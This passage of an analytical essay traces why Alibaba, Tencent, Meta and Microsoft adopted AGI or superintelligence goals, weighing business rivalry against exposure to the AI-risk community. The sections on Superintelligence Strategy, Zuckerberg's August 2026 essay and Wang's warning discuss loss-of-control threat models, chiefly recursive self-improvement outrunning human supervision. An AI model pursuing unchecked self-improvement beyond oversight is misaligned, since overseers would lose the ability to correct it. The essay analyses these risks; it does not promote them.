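Like Liang in his investor meeting, Wu described self-improving AI without mentioning its dangers. He promised cures for diseases, new materials and interstellar travel, and used the word "singularity" for the moment when progress would speed up beyond imagination.

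Afra thinks Wu meant what he said. She describes him as a reserved, technically minded man who had rarely spoken in public, so a speech devoted to superintelligence was unusual for him. In her view, he borrowed heavily from Silicon Valley. She compares him to a beginner playing the part of Kevin Kelly, an American writer who describes technology as a force that evolves in its own direction. If the comparison is right, Wu's vision came from a tradition of technological optimism that shares much of the safety community's vocabulary but is far less fearful of the technology.

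Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, wrote in his introduction to her essay that Wu had seemed sincere to him too, but that the financial markets probably explained more. Alibaba's shares had jumped on news of its cloud business and spending plans, and investors were rewarding Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle for similar promises. Alibaba's leaders therefore had a strong financial reason to present it as China's most committed AGI company.

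Wu may well have believed what he said and also known that investors would like it. The markets explain why he spoke in 2025, which belief alone does not. The rest of the speech also supports Schneider's reading. After discussing superintelligence, Wu argued that large models would become the operating system of the future, that the tokens customers pay for (the small pieces of text that a model processes) would be its electricity, and that Alibaba's cloud should supply both. But a cloud company could have sold the same capacity by describing AI agents in offices and factories, without a third stage in which machines redesign themselves, so that part of the speech is the best evidence for Afra's reading.

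Lin's remarks four months later suggest that Wu's vision had not spread widely within the company. He said that his team used the vast majority of its computing power to serve customers, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. He described AGI as solving the "long tail" of rare problems for which users have searched everywhere and found no help. Such an AI would be very useful, but it would fall far short of the self-improving machine Wu described in his speech.

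### Yao Shunyu's move to Tencent

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, hired its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, from OpenAI. Yao studied at Tsinghua and took a doctorate at Princeton before joining OpenAI in 2024, where he worked on Operator and Deep Research, two products that carry out tasks on the web. On 17 December 2025 Tencent announced that he would report directly to its president and run the departments that build its language models and the computing systems behind them, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). Among the Chinese firms considered here, Tencent is the clearest case of exposure to the AI-risk community through staff, because Yao came straight from a laboratory with founders from that community and took charge of Tencent's model development.

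On 5 June 2026 Dowson Tong, a senior Tencent executive, interviewed Yao on stage and asked what mattered most in the next phase of AI. Yao answered "establishing a long-term, AGI-based organization in China", according to the transcript published as Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026). The transcript is a machine translation, so the wording may not be exact. Zheng and Liao, in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’*, reported him as saying that China needed such an organisation, which might mean any company or institute. But Yao then said he hoped to bring more exploration into "our organization", so he evidently had Tencent in mind.

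It is less certain that Tencent has adopted the goal. Tong did not use the term AGI in the conversation and spoke about customers, products and the cost of running models. Yao said he had joined because Tencent had good problems to work on, a lot of information about what its users were doing, and an honest culture. Of these firms, Tencent has the most direct link to OpenAI's staff, but it has so far made one of the weakest commitments to AGI.

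Yao, too, had the goal before he worked at OpenAI. At AGI-Next he recalled giving talks in Silicon Valley in 2022 and 2023, and said that his first slide had called autonomous learning the most important aspect of ASI. He joined OpenAI a year or more later, but its published results had persuaded him much earlier. When he began his doctorate in 2019, he chose to work with GPT-2, and he says he already believed that a machine that predicts the next word could one day automate everything.

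He seems to have brought a taste for risky research from there. He told the summit that Chinese researchers prefer problems already shown to be solvable, and that too few of them try new paradigms. When the moderator asked which company was most likely to produce the next paradigm, he named OpenAI.

There is little evidence that he also brought its worries. He told Tong that his 2024 thesis listed four directions for future work, the second of which was "safe and robust deployment". This could refer to catastrophic risk, but it could equally mean an agent that doesn't delete its user's files. When he discussed robustness in 2026, he meant getting simple tasks right the first time, which saves customers money. He also mentioned the anxiety in Silicon Valley, meaning the belief that AI will take everyone's job within a year or two, but he set it aside, saying that AI is a long-term game and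 that today feels like the 1970s, when the personal computer was new.

Yao must have heard stronger worries than that. But he joined OpenAI only after it had dissolved its Superalignment team and Leike had left, when the people most concerned about superintelligence had less influence there. A conference for Tencent's cloud customers was also a poor place to talk about disaster. He has brought OpenAI's ambition to Tencent without publicly expressing its founders' fears.

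### Engineers who read LessWrong

Some Chinese engineers read the safety community's writing directly. In *Topology of "China AI"*, Afra Wang (2025) interviewed one who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. She calls him H because he cannot disclose his name or employer. H debates on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. When ChatGPT came out, he deleted Zhihu, the main Chinese site for technical discussion, because he found only recycled opinions there, and spent many hours on LessWrong instead.

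H read the forum for the engineering. He remembers discussions about what the transformer design really represents, and says that people in his line of work were thrilled by the technology and did not yet feel today's "AI doom anxiety". Although the forum was created largely out of concern about AI, readers like H used it to learn how to build AI. That is a form of influence, but he began reading in earnest only after ChatGPT's release, and nothing suggests that he had a say in his company's goals. Afra assumes that there are countless engineers like him, and she may be right, but she gives no estimate.

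Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examines "Way to AGI", a Chinese online guide to AI that has had more than two million visitors since April 2023. The guide recommends 129 foreign sources, and she judged that only three of them focus explicitly on AGI: Yudkowsky, Ben Goertzel and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Most of the others are investors, executives and well-known researchers from large companies. Among the guide's hundreds of documents, she found two articles about AGI as a concept, both mainly about business trends. Users can easily find Yudkowsky through the guide, but she concluded that for them "AGI" stands for Silicon Valley's glamour and the hope of quick money.

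Afra and H think much the same is true of China's technology leaders. Afra suspects they talk about AGI because the word brings prestige and government subsidies, and H could name only Liang as truly committed to it. But the word brought Yan neither in his early meetings with investors, which counts against this broad judgement. In 2026, The Wire China also called it a misconception to infer from Beijing's interest in practical uses that Chinese laboratories don't care about the frontier. A few dozen people decide what those laboratories aim for, and neither government policy nor a hobbyists' guide is good evidence of what those people believe.

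The interview with H describes an engineer who reads Yudkowsky in private, which is compatible with Afra's claim that China has no public prophets of AI risk. China does have scientists who warn of catastrophe. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither is known to have drawn a founder into the field or introduced one to investors, as Yudkowsky did for DeepMind. Afra's claim holds in that narrower sense, which removes one way warnings could have spread the goal in China.

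By January 2026, fears about AGI were familiar enough that speakers at AGI-Next responded to them. Yang quoted a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, about why people should keep developing AGI. Kimi had replied that giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. Yang had evidently encountered the argument for stopping and rejected it, though he said so almost three years after founding Moonshot.

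Other speakers showed that Chinese developers study firms with AI-risk founders selectively. The moderator, Li Guangmi, called Anthropic a great inspiration for China, referring to its focus on business customers, coding and agents. At the end of the panel he hoped that China would have several Ilya Sutskevers of its own in three to five years, by which he meant that young researchers should get more computing power, not that China should have another Superalignment team.

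Zhang Bo, an elderly professor and one of the most respected figures in Chinese AI, closed the summit and came closest to giving a warning. He said people want AI to take on harder tasks but also fear that it will become a new kind of subject with a will of its own. He urged companies to think about alignment, but doubted that machines should simply align with humans, whom he described as greedy and deceptive. He thought the people who build and use AI need governing more than the machines do. He told company leaders that they did not need to think about conscious machines yet. He also said he used to oppose his students starting businesses, but since large language models arrived, he has believed the most outstanding students should.

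## Meta's turn to superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg had negotiated with DeepMind's founders and argued about AI risk with Elon Musk years before he made general intelligence Meta's aim. He thought the warnings were wrong and said so in public. By contrast, no record shows that Liang Wenfeng or Eddie Wu had met anyone from the safety community before taking up AGI as a goal.

| Date | Contact with AI-risk arguments | Steps at Meta |
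|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Zuckerberg tries to buy DeepMind | Facebook opens an AI laboratory |
| 2014 | Musk warns him over dinner | |
| 2017 | Zuckerberg and Musk quarrel in public | |
| 2021 | | Facebook becomes Meta and bets on virtual worlds |
| January 2024 | | General intelligence becomes the goal |
| March 2025 | Alexandr Wang co-writes *Superintelligence Strategy* | |
| April 2025 | | Llama 4 disappoints; Zuckerberg calls Wang |
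| June 2025 | | Scale AI deal; Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| July 2025 | | *Personal Superintelligence* letter |

### Zuckerberg's early contacts

Zuckerberg's talks with DeepMind failed in late 2013, and Google bought the company in January 2014. DeepMind's founders made Google promise to set up an ethics board, so Zuckerberg had probably heard their worries about AI too. In December 2013 Facebook, as Meta was then called, opened its own AI laboratory under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. After AlexNet, every large internet company wanted researchers in this field to improve its search results, advertising or photo recognition. Zuckerberg's bid therefore shows that he valued DeepMind's team, but it isn't evidence that he shared the company's goal.

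A few months later Zuckerberg personally invested in Vicarious, a Californian start-up that aimed to reproduce in software the part of the brain that handles sight, language and reasoning. Musk invested in the same round and later said he wanted to keep an eye on AI because he thought it might be dangerous. A stake in Vicarious is therefore weak evidence of what an investor believed about AI.

In November 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto. LeCun and other Facebook colleagues joined them and tried to talk Musk out of his fears about AI. According to LeCun, Musk answered that he genuinely believed AI was dangerous. Zuckerberg and LeCun thus heard the concern directly from Musk, who had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* three months earlier.

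The quarrel became public in July 2017. During a live video, Zuckerberg said he did not understand people who drummed up doomsday scenarios and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about it and that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

Two of Facebook's earliest backers became important funders of the safety community. Peter Thiel, its first outside investor, gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind. Dustin Moskovitz, who founded Facebook with Zuckerberg and left in 2008, later became one of the largest donors to work on AI risk. Neither man is known to have discussed the subject with Zuckerberg.

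There is some evidence that Zuckerberg took an early interest in human-level AI. In a 2015 magazine interview, he said he wanted Facebook to do better than people at seeing, hearing, language and "general cognition" within five to ten years, which is close to a definition of AGI. But he did not organise the company around that goal. In 2021, a year after GPT-3, he renamed the company Meta and committed it to the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. This suggests he was not yet convinced that AGI was near and worth building.

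### LeCun's dissent

LeCun, Zuckerberg's senior adviser on AI, has disagreed with the safety community for years and gave Zuckerberg reasons to dismiss its warnings. In a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. They said that people have that desire because they evolved as social animals competing for status, and that engineers have no need to build it into a machine. In 2023 LeCun called the idea that AI might take over the world "preposterously ridiculous".

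LeCun wanted to build machines as intelligent as people, and in 2022 he published a long proposal for doing it. But he dislikes the term "AGI" because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised, and he doubts that language models alone can reach human-level intelligence. He expected progress to come from systems that learn how the physical world behaves, as infants do.

Zuckerberg said in April 2024 that the laboratory was meant from the start to produce useful inventions on the way to general intelligence. He had already announced that goal by then, so he may have been attributing it to the laboratory's 2013 plans in hindsight. LeCun's proposal gives the claim some support. However, LeCun probably did not suggest either the wording of Meta's goal or the plan to reach it by making language models larger, since he objected to both.

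### General intelligence becomes the goal

Meta's researchers were following OpenAI's results before ChatGPT came out. In May 2022 they released OPT-175B, a language model designed to match GPT-3, and gave other researchers access to it. Zuckerberg set up a product group for generative AI only in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, and announced the goal of general intelligence in January 2024.

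In January 2024, Zuckerberg gave a practical reason, besides recruitment, for pursuing general intelligence. The assistants Meta wanted to offer users, creators and businesses would need reasoning, planning, coding and memory, so the company had to advance in all of these. He said Meta had once thought coding unimportant because few people would ask programming questions on WhatsApp, but its researchers then found that training on code helped a model reason about other subjects. He also said he cared about the breadth of general intelligence, whether or not it reached or exceeded the human level.

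On this account, Meta began with a chatbot and found that a good one needed general abilities. That would explain why a company that copies a rival's product might also copy its goal, which is hard to account for by imitation alone. It would also make general intelligence a means of improving Meta's products. But a company could learn the same lesson about coding and just say it was building a better assistant, so the lesson doesn't explain why Zuckerberg used language like OpenAI's.

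Meta had already prepared, partly because it feared competitors. In the same April 2024 interview, Zuckerberg recalled ordering chips in 2022 because the company had been short of them when it tried to catch up with TikTok's video recommendations. He ordered twice what the recommendations needed, in case something else came along. Like High-Flyer, Meta bought its chips before it declared its goal, but Zuckerberg acknowledged that he had not known what the extra ones would be for.

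### Llama 4 and the 44-minute call

By the spring of 2025 Meta had a unit called AGI Foundations, which developed its Llama models. *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta’s $14 billion bet* (Goldman and Garfinkle, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg was growing frustrated because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept overtaking Llama. Eleven of the fourteen original Llama authors had left for competitors.

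Meta released Llama 4 that April. Critics accused the company of rushing it out and inflating its test scores, which Meta denied. By then DeepSeek, a much smaller company, was ahead of Meta in open models, which anyone can download. Fortune reported that Meta had repeatedly delayed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Meta also had no model that worked through a problem in steps before answering, as the newest models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did. LeCun later said that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4.

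Zuckerberg began asking outsiders for advice, including Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI. Scale employed tens of thousands of people to label data and rate answers for companies that trained AI models. Meta had been a customer since 2019 and had bought shares in 2024. Witman recounts that Wang was in a staff meeting when he got a WhatsApp message asking if he had time for a call. Zuckerberg remembers the call lasting about 44 minutes.

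Two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. He recommended building a small team of exceptional researchers and being willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was ready to rebuild the team and wanted someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their employers.

Both men told this story in October 2026, when Meta had a successful new product, and they may have made it neater than it was. Goldman and Garfinkle's report, published more than a year earlier in June 2025, supports its outline. It also describes the two men growing closer that April, when Zuckerberg got in touch. In both accounts, Zuckerberg went to Wang because Meta was losing, not because Wang had persuaded him that superintelligence was possible.

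### The Scale deal and the new laboratory

Zuckerberg invited Wang to his houses at Lake Tahoe and in Palo Alto and asked him to join Meta. Wang refused at first, saying that any deal had to reward Scale's investors. During May, the proposed investment grew from $5 billion to $14.3 billion, for 49% of Scale in nonvoting shares. Meta also agreed to spend at least $500 million a year on Scale's data for five years. If Wang left Meta, Meta's stake in Scale would convert into more shares and dilute the other owners, which gave him a reason to stay.

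Meta announced the deal on 12 June 2025. Fortune (2025) called superintelligence Zuckerberg's latest change of direction after the metaverse and described it as a new name for what rivals called AGI. On that reading, Meta's goal had not changed. In another report, published two days before the deal, Fortune (2025) said that a quest that once looked like science fiction had become a common way for AI companies to attract talent.

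Zuckerberg had two recent examples of AI developers using the word "superintelligence". Ilya Sutskever had used it in the name of his company, Safe Superintelligence, since June 2024. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was now aiming for superintelligence. Zuckerberg needed to recruit from the staff of both companies, and he tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 before he settled on Wang.

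On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that he was putting all of Meta's work on large models into a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In the memo, which Fortune printed in full, he wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he would do what it took for Meta to lead. Wang became chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, an investor who had run the programming site GitHub and advised Meta for a year, joined him to lead products and applied research. A new group inside the unit would work on the next generation of models and aim to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

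The memo named eleven recruits. Seven had worked at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. The eleventh came from the voice-assistant company Sesame after a career at Google. One recruit, Jack Rae, had led the work on DeepMind's Gopher model. Another, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT, and Zuckerberg soon made him the unit's chief scientist.

Zuckerberg recruited these people to pursue a goal Meta already had. His memo describes them only by the systems and methods they had developed, such as GPT-4o's voice mode, and does not mention work on safety. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the departures felt like someone "breaking into our home" (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*). Through the hires, Meta acquired much of its rivals' practical knowledge, and possibly some of their beliefs about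 what that knowledge was for.

### What "personal superintelligence" means

The founding memo set the goal of "personal superintelligence for everyone", which Zuckerberg explained in a public letter that Meta published on 30 July. "Personal" means that individuals direct the system. Zuckerberg contrasts this with the view of others in the industry, who he says want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output".

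In the letter, Zuckerberg also presents superintelligence as a technical advance, writing that Meta has seen its AI systems begin to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. He says that it will raise new safety concerns and that Meta will have to be careful about which models it releases openly.

Wang and Friedman helped write the text on personal superintelligence. In a podcast interview translated in Huxiu's *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026), Wang recalled telling Zuckerberg before the Scale deal that AGI would take over most of the things people have to do. People would then spend more time on the things they want to do, such as hobbies, friends and family, which are what Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook are for. Since Meta also reached 3.5 billion people a day, Wang argued, it could be one of the great winners if AGI or superintelligence arrived.

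Wang says that many of these thoughts went into the idea of personal superintelligence. They amount to a business case, and he does not mention discussing catastrophe with Zuckerberg at that stage. If his memory is accurate, Wang told Zuckerberg, his future employer, how superintelligence could make Meta more important shortly after co-writing a paper on its dangers.

Meta also uses the phrase more loosely. In January 2026 Zuckerberg told investors to expect a big year for "delivering personal superintelligence". In September Meta released Muse, an agent that carries out tasks for its user. In a conversation transcribed in *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Wang said he used Muse to find obscure teas on farms in Taiwan and Japan, and Zuckerberg said it watched him practise martial arts and corrected his balance between rounds. A system could provide these useful services without exceeding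 people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in July 2026 that the company was renting models from some of its competitors to help build personal superintelligence. A company can hardly be the first to reach superintelligence with a rented model, so "personal superintelligence" must refer to a product here. Meta was still training its own models. It had released Muse Spark in April after spending nine months rebuilding its methods, and Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that the new methods matched an earlier Llama 4 model's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power.

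Zuckerberg seems to use "superintelligence" for both a consumer product and the much more capable system that he expects to power it later. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, pointed out that his vision matched the products Meta had always built, which keep people engaged and sell advertisements. That is a good reason to suspect that the term is just a label for more such products. However, Zuckerberg has also discussed superintelligence as something that could outgrow human control, which would make no sense for an assistant in a pair of glasses.

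### Wang and *Superintelligence Strategy*

Wang is the best evidence that the safety community's ideas could have entered Meta through its staff. On 5 March 2025, about a month before Llama 4 came out, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The paper proposes a way for governments to deal with AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

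The paper has three parts:

1. **Deterrence.** A state that gained sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage any such project, first by hacking it and in the last resort by bombing its data centres. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that the threat of sabotage could keep states from attempting to dominate.
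2. **Nonproliferation.** Governments should keep track of advanced chips and protect the files that contain powerful models, so that terrorists cannot use AI to make viruses or attack infrastructure.
3. **Competitiveness.** States should still build up their strength in AI, for instance by making chips at home.

The paper treats loss of control as a serious risk. It describes an "intelligence recursion" in which many copies of an AI researcher improve the next generation of AI, compressing perhaps ten years of progress into one, too fast for people to supervise. The idea comes directly from the safety community and goes back to I. J. Good's remarks of 1965. The paper also opposed a government crash programme like the Manhattan Project, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*.

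Wang's connection to the Center for AI Safety went beyond one paper. Scale and the centre had worked together since at least March 2024, when they published a test for model knowledge that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. In January 2025 they released Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The centre's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* introduced *Superintelligence Strategy* alongside a paper on measuring honesty in AI systems, another joint project with Scale. Hendrycks also became an adviser to Scale in late 2024, for a salary of one dollar.

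In 2019 Wang's company, Scale, did some of the earliest work on learning from human feedback with the OpenAI team that later founded Anthropic. Altman lived in Wang's apartment for some months during the pandemic, according to TIME's *Former Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang on AI’s Potential and Its ‘Deficiencies’*. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, people looking for a temporary replacement approached Wang and Friedman, the two future leaders of Meta's new laboratory, and both declined.

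Wang had encountered the safety community and engaged with its arguments before he joined Meta, but that doesn't show that these arguments drew him to superintelligence. He had warned about China's progress in AI since a visit there in 2018, and in January 2025 Scale told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. The paper combined his concern about China with Hendrycks's concern about catastrophe. It gave no clear reason to run a private superintelligence laboratory, since it implied that an American project close to success would invite Chinese sabotage.

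### Did these ideas move Zuckerberg?

The best evidence that Wang's beliefs about superintelligence influenced Meta is Zuckerberg's founding memo. It praises Wang for a "clear sense of the historic importance of superintelligence", so Zuckerberg valued his beliefs on the subject as well as his skill at recruiting. The word "superintelligence" also appeared in Meta's plans only after the two men began talking. Wang had published a paper with that word in its title a few weeks earlier and could well have suggested it.

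Zuckerberg had named general intelligence as Meta's goal fifteen months before the call. He says Wang had impressed him for years, so he did not need the paper to notice him. When the two men describe how they came to work together, they talk about Llama 4, recruitment and what Meta could offer consumers. The podcast Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* introduced Wang in May 2026 as Zuckerberg's "rescue plan" when he felt Meta was fading in the AI race. The host's phrase fits what Zuckerberg has said about the spring of 2025.

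Zuckerberg also came to favour giving superintelligence to everyone, whereas Wang's paper recommends keeping dangerous capabilities away from most people. Wang probably did not convert him to the safety community's view, since he spent the following year arguing against it.

### The essay of August 2026

In late July 2026, Zuckerberg wrote in a newspaper article that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence, not whether it would exist, as the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reported. On 10 August he expanded this into an essay of about 6,500 words, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*.

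The essay shows that he had by then thought about the safety community's central problem, and in it he rejects the usual solution. He writes that many people hope to perfect or align AI until it becomes a single benevolent superintelligence. He thinks this cannot work because people's values conflict, and a single system would have to put some ahead of others. He prefers a balance of power among many agents that serve different people. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, courts would work better than they do now.

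He also redefines alignment as making an agent share its user's goals. He argues that people will not trust their private lives to agents that act against them, so if billions of people use agents, developers must have solved alignment. This inference is weak because people can trust a product that does not deserve it, and the safety community's main fear is of a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough not to. A balance among agents also helps only if enough of them remain under their users' control.

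Zuckerberg admits that self-improving AI creates a dilemma for his plan. A laboratory that does not devote substantial computing power to its AI's self-improvement will fall behind, but one that does might produce the single dominant system he fears. He proposes that Meta and other companies build so much computing capacity that they can devote enough to self-improvement "to remain competitive" and still use most of it for people's own goals. This reasoning is based almost entirely on rivalry, since he regards self-improvement as dangerous and plans to pursue it because others will.

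Zuckerberg told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others discuss. He had already argued in 2024 that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. This concern also suits Meta, which has billions of users and was then behind the leading laboratories. In the essay, he finds it surprising that so many AI developers talk of doom, and says he does not understand why anyone who expected AI to make most people irrelevant would rush to build it. In 2017 he had similarly said that he did not understand pessimists.

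Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, replied that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment". He asked governments to help pause advanced AI development, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Wang's warning

Three months later, Wang sounded much more like Aguirre. On 22 November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving. He expected models to automate all of AI research, and found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He also warned that AI might advance research in biology and weapons faster than people could keep up with, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

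The post drew more than 8 million views in half a day and angry replies from both the American left and right. Lichtenberg reported that Wang then said he had meant that "this path is not inevitable". Wang had already called it lazy thinking to believe that superintelligence is bound to come and that the only problem is making it safe. Zuckerberg's article in July had come close to saying that superintelligence is bound to come, by treating its existence as settled.

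Wang argued that companies could choose differently, citing Zuckerberg's wish to use most computing power for customers and Meta's decision to delay Muse for months. If he meant the seven months of work before the agent's release, he had given another reason for them in an October interview. He said then that the team had listed more than a hundred abilities a good agent needed, and that early versions failed on too many of them.

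Wang's 2026 warning repeats an argument from *Superintelligence Strategy*, so he apparently held this concern before he joined Meta, rather than adopting it later to suit the public mood. It had little visible effect on Meta's goal. The company kept pursuing superintelligence, and Zuckerberg kept arguing that the fears were exaggerated.

### Rivalry, early interest and staff

Rivalry explains the timing of both of Meta's declarations. The company organised itself around general intelligence after ChatGPT and around superintelligence after Llama 4. Both kinds of imitation probably played a part in the first change, because ChatGPT showed both what language models could do and who was ahead. In 2025 Meta's own model disappointed while its competitors' results kept improving. If Llama 4 had done well, Zuckerberg would have had little reason to replace his team or pay $14.3 billion to bring in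 Wang.

Early in 2026, according to Wang, Anthropic's success with coding agents put pressure on the whole industry to compete with it. Meta chose to concentrate on personal agents instead. It had taken up its rivals' goal but tried to sell something different, unlike the Japanese firms that copied Suntory's honey drink.

Zuckerberg's early interest in AI gave Meta a strong laboratory and, in 2015, a loose ambition to match human abilities. That interest may also have made him quicker to respond to ChatGPT. But he did not make AGI the company's purpose after AlexNet or GPT-3, even though he had researchers in LeCun's laboratory to explain the results to him.

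Zuckerberg's direct exposure to the AI-risk community's ideas is better documented than the Chinese founders', but he rejected the warnings and waited about a decade before taking up the goal. Exposure through staff more plausibly explains the second declaration, since Wang and Friedman helped define personal superintelligence and Wang may have suggested the word. Their known contribution was a way for Meta to profit from superintelligence, which did not depend on the safety community's fears.

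There is a stronger case that Meta depended on the AI-risk community indirectly. The rivals whose success most frustrated Zuckerberg were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all had founders from that community. Without those founders, he might still have tried to catch up with Google or DeepSeek, but if those companies had been selling a better search engine or a cheaper chatbot, he would have had much less reason to call his project superintelligence.

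## Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon have both funded and hired from laboratories whose founders came from the AI-risk community. Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI and later put its AI division under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Amazon had pledged $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024 and opened an AGI laboratory under David Luan, OpenAI's former head of engineering. Neither company's founders came from the AI-risk community, but that matters less once people from OpenAI or DeepMind are helping to choose the goal. The two companies are still useful for testing the explanations if there is a record of their aims before those people arrived.

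### Microsoft's fear of Google

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft made many of Microsoft's internal emails public. The early ones are mostly about cloud computing. On 12 December 2015, hours after OpenAI announced its founding, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his team whether anyone had invited the company to take part. GeekWire reports that he had noticed Amazon's cloud business among the donors. Microsoft won OpenAI as a customer the next year. An internal presentation from August 2016 listed the deal's benefits as prestige, publicity and the chance to attract developers.

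By January 2018 OpenAI wanted far more computing power, and Microsoft's executives doubted it was worth the cost. Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing, but that Musk was telling everyone it was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs, according to TechCentral.ie. Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist, suspected that OpenAI was trying to beat people at the game Dota 2 partly because Musk wanted to show why everyone should be concerned about AI. Hearing from Musk's side that AGI was near and dangerous did not persuade these executives to spend more.

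Google's progress changed Microsoft's thinking about AI. In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, a June 2019 email exchange (Nadella and Scott, 2019), chief technology officer Kevin Scott admitted that he had been highly dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing at games. He took them more seriously once they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

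Scott's main example was BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters (the numbers a neural network learns). Microsoft knew the design but took about six months to train its own version. By then Google had had a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models. Scott could already see the results in Google's search answers and Gmail's sentence completion. He wrote that he "got very, very worried", and he thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

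Scott and the finance chief, Amy Hood, asked the board that month to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Scott warned in their memo that building a programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky. He also wanted a customer demanding enough to show Microsoft how its cloud service, Azure, needed to improve.

This is good evidence of imitation for both motives. Scott learned from Google's results that large language models mattered, and Google's products threatened Microsoft's. It is much weaker evidence of wanting to build AGI, which the published parts of his email do not mention. BERT also came from a part of Google that AI-risk founders had not influenced, so Microsoft would have had a reason to build language models even if OpenAI had never existed.

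According to Nadella's testimony, Bill Gates argued against investing in OpenAI and wanted Microsoft to "just do our own." Like Musk, Gates was concerned about superintelligence. He said so publicly in January 2015 and recommended Bostrom's book two months later. The safety community's ideas had therefore reached Microsoft well before Suleyman did, although Gates doesn't count as an AI-risk founder here because he had co-founded the company 40 years earlier.

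### What the contract allowed

The 2019 agreement gave Microsoft rights only to technology OpenAI developed before reaching AGI. OpenAI announced that the money would support "building beneficial AGI", so Microsoft was funding an attempt to build AGI while accepting that it might have no commercial claim on the result.

The contract also kept Microsoft from trying to build AGI itself. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* cites a Wall Street Journal report for the ban and its end date. Goldman and Kahn also report a cap on the computing power Microsoft could use to train any one model. Larger models and more training text both require more computation, so the cap restricted both.

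*Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Suleyman as saying that the cap confined Microsoft to small language models. MAI-1-preview, the division's first general-purpose language model to be tested in public, ranked well down the leaderboards in August 2025. But Microsoft said it trained the model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, more and better chips than High-Flyer bought in 2021. The cap therefore seems to have allowed a substantial model, and Suleyman had a reason to blame the contract for its disappointing performance.

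Because so much depended on AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI had to agree on what it was and who would decide when it had been achieved. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how their answers changed.

| Agreement | Test for AGI | Effect on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work; OpenAI's board decides | Loses rights to technology from AGI onwards |
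| 2023 | Adds "sufficient AGI": a system able to earn investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total | Loses its exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | An independent expert panel must confirm OpenAI's declaration | Keeps rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI |
| April 2026 | None that affects payments or the licence | Keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032 |

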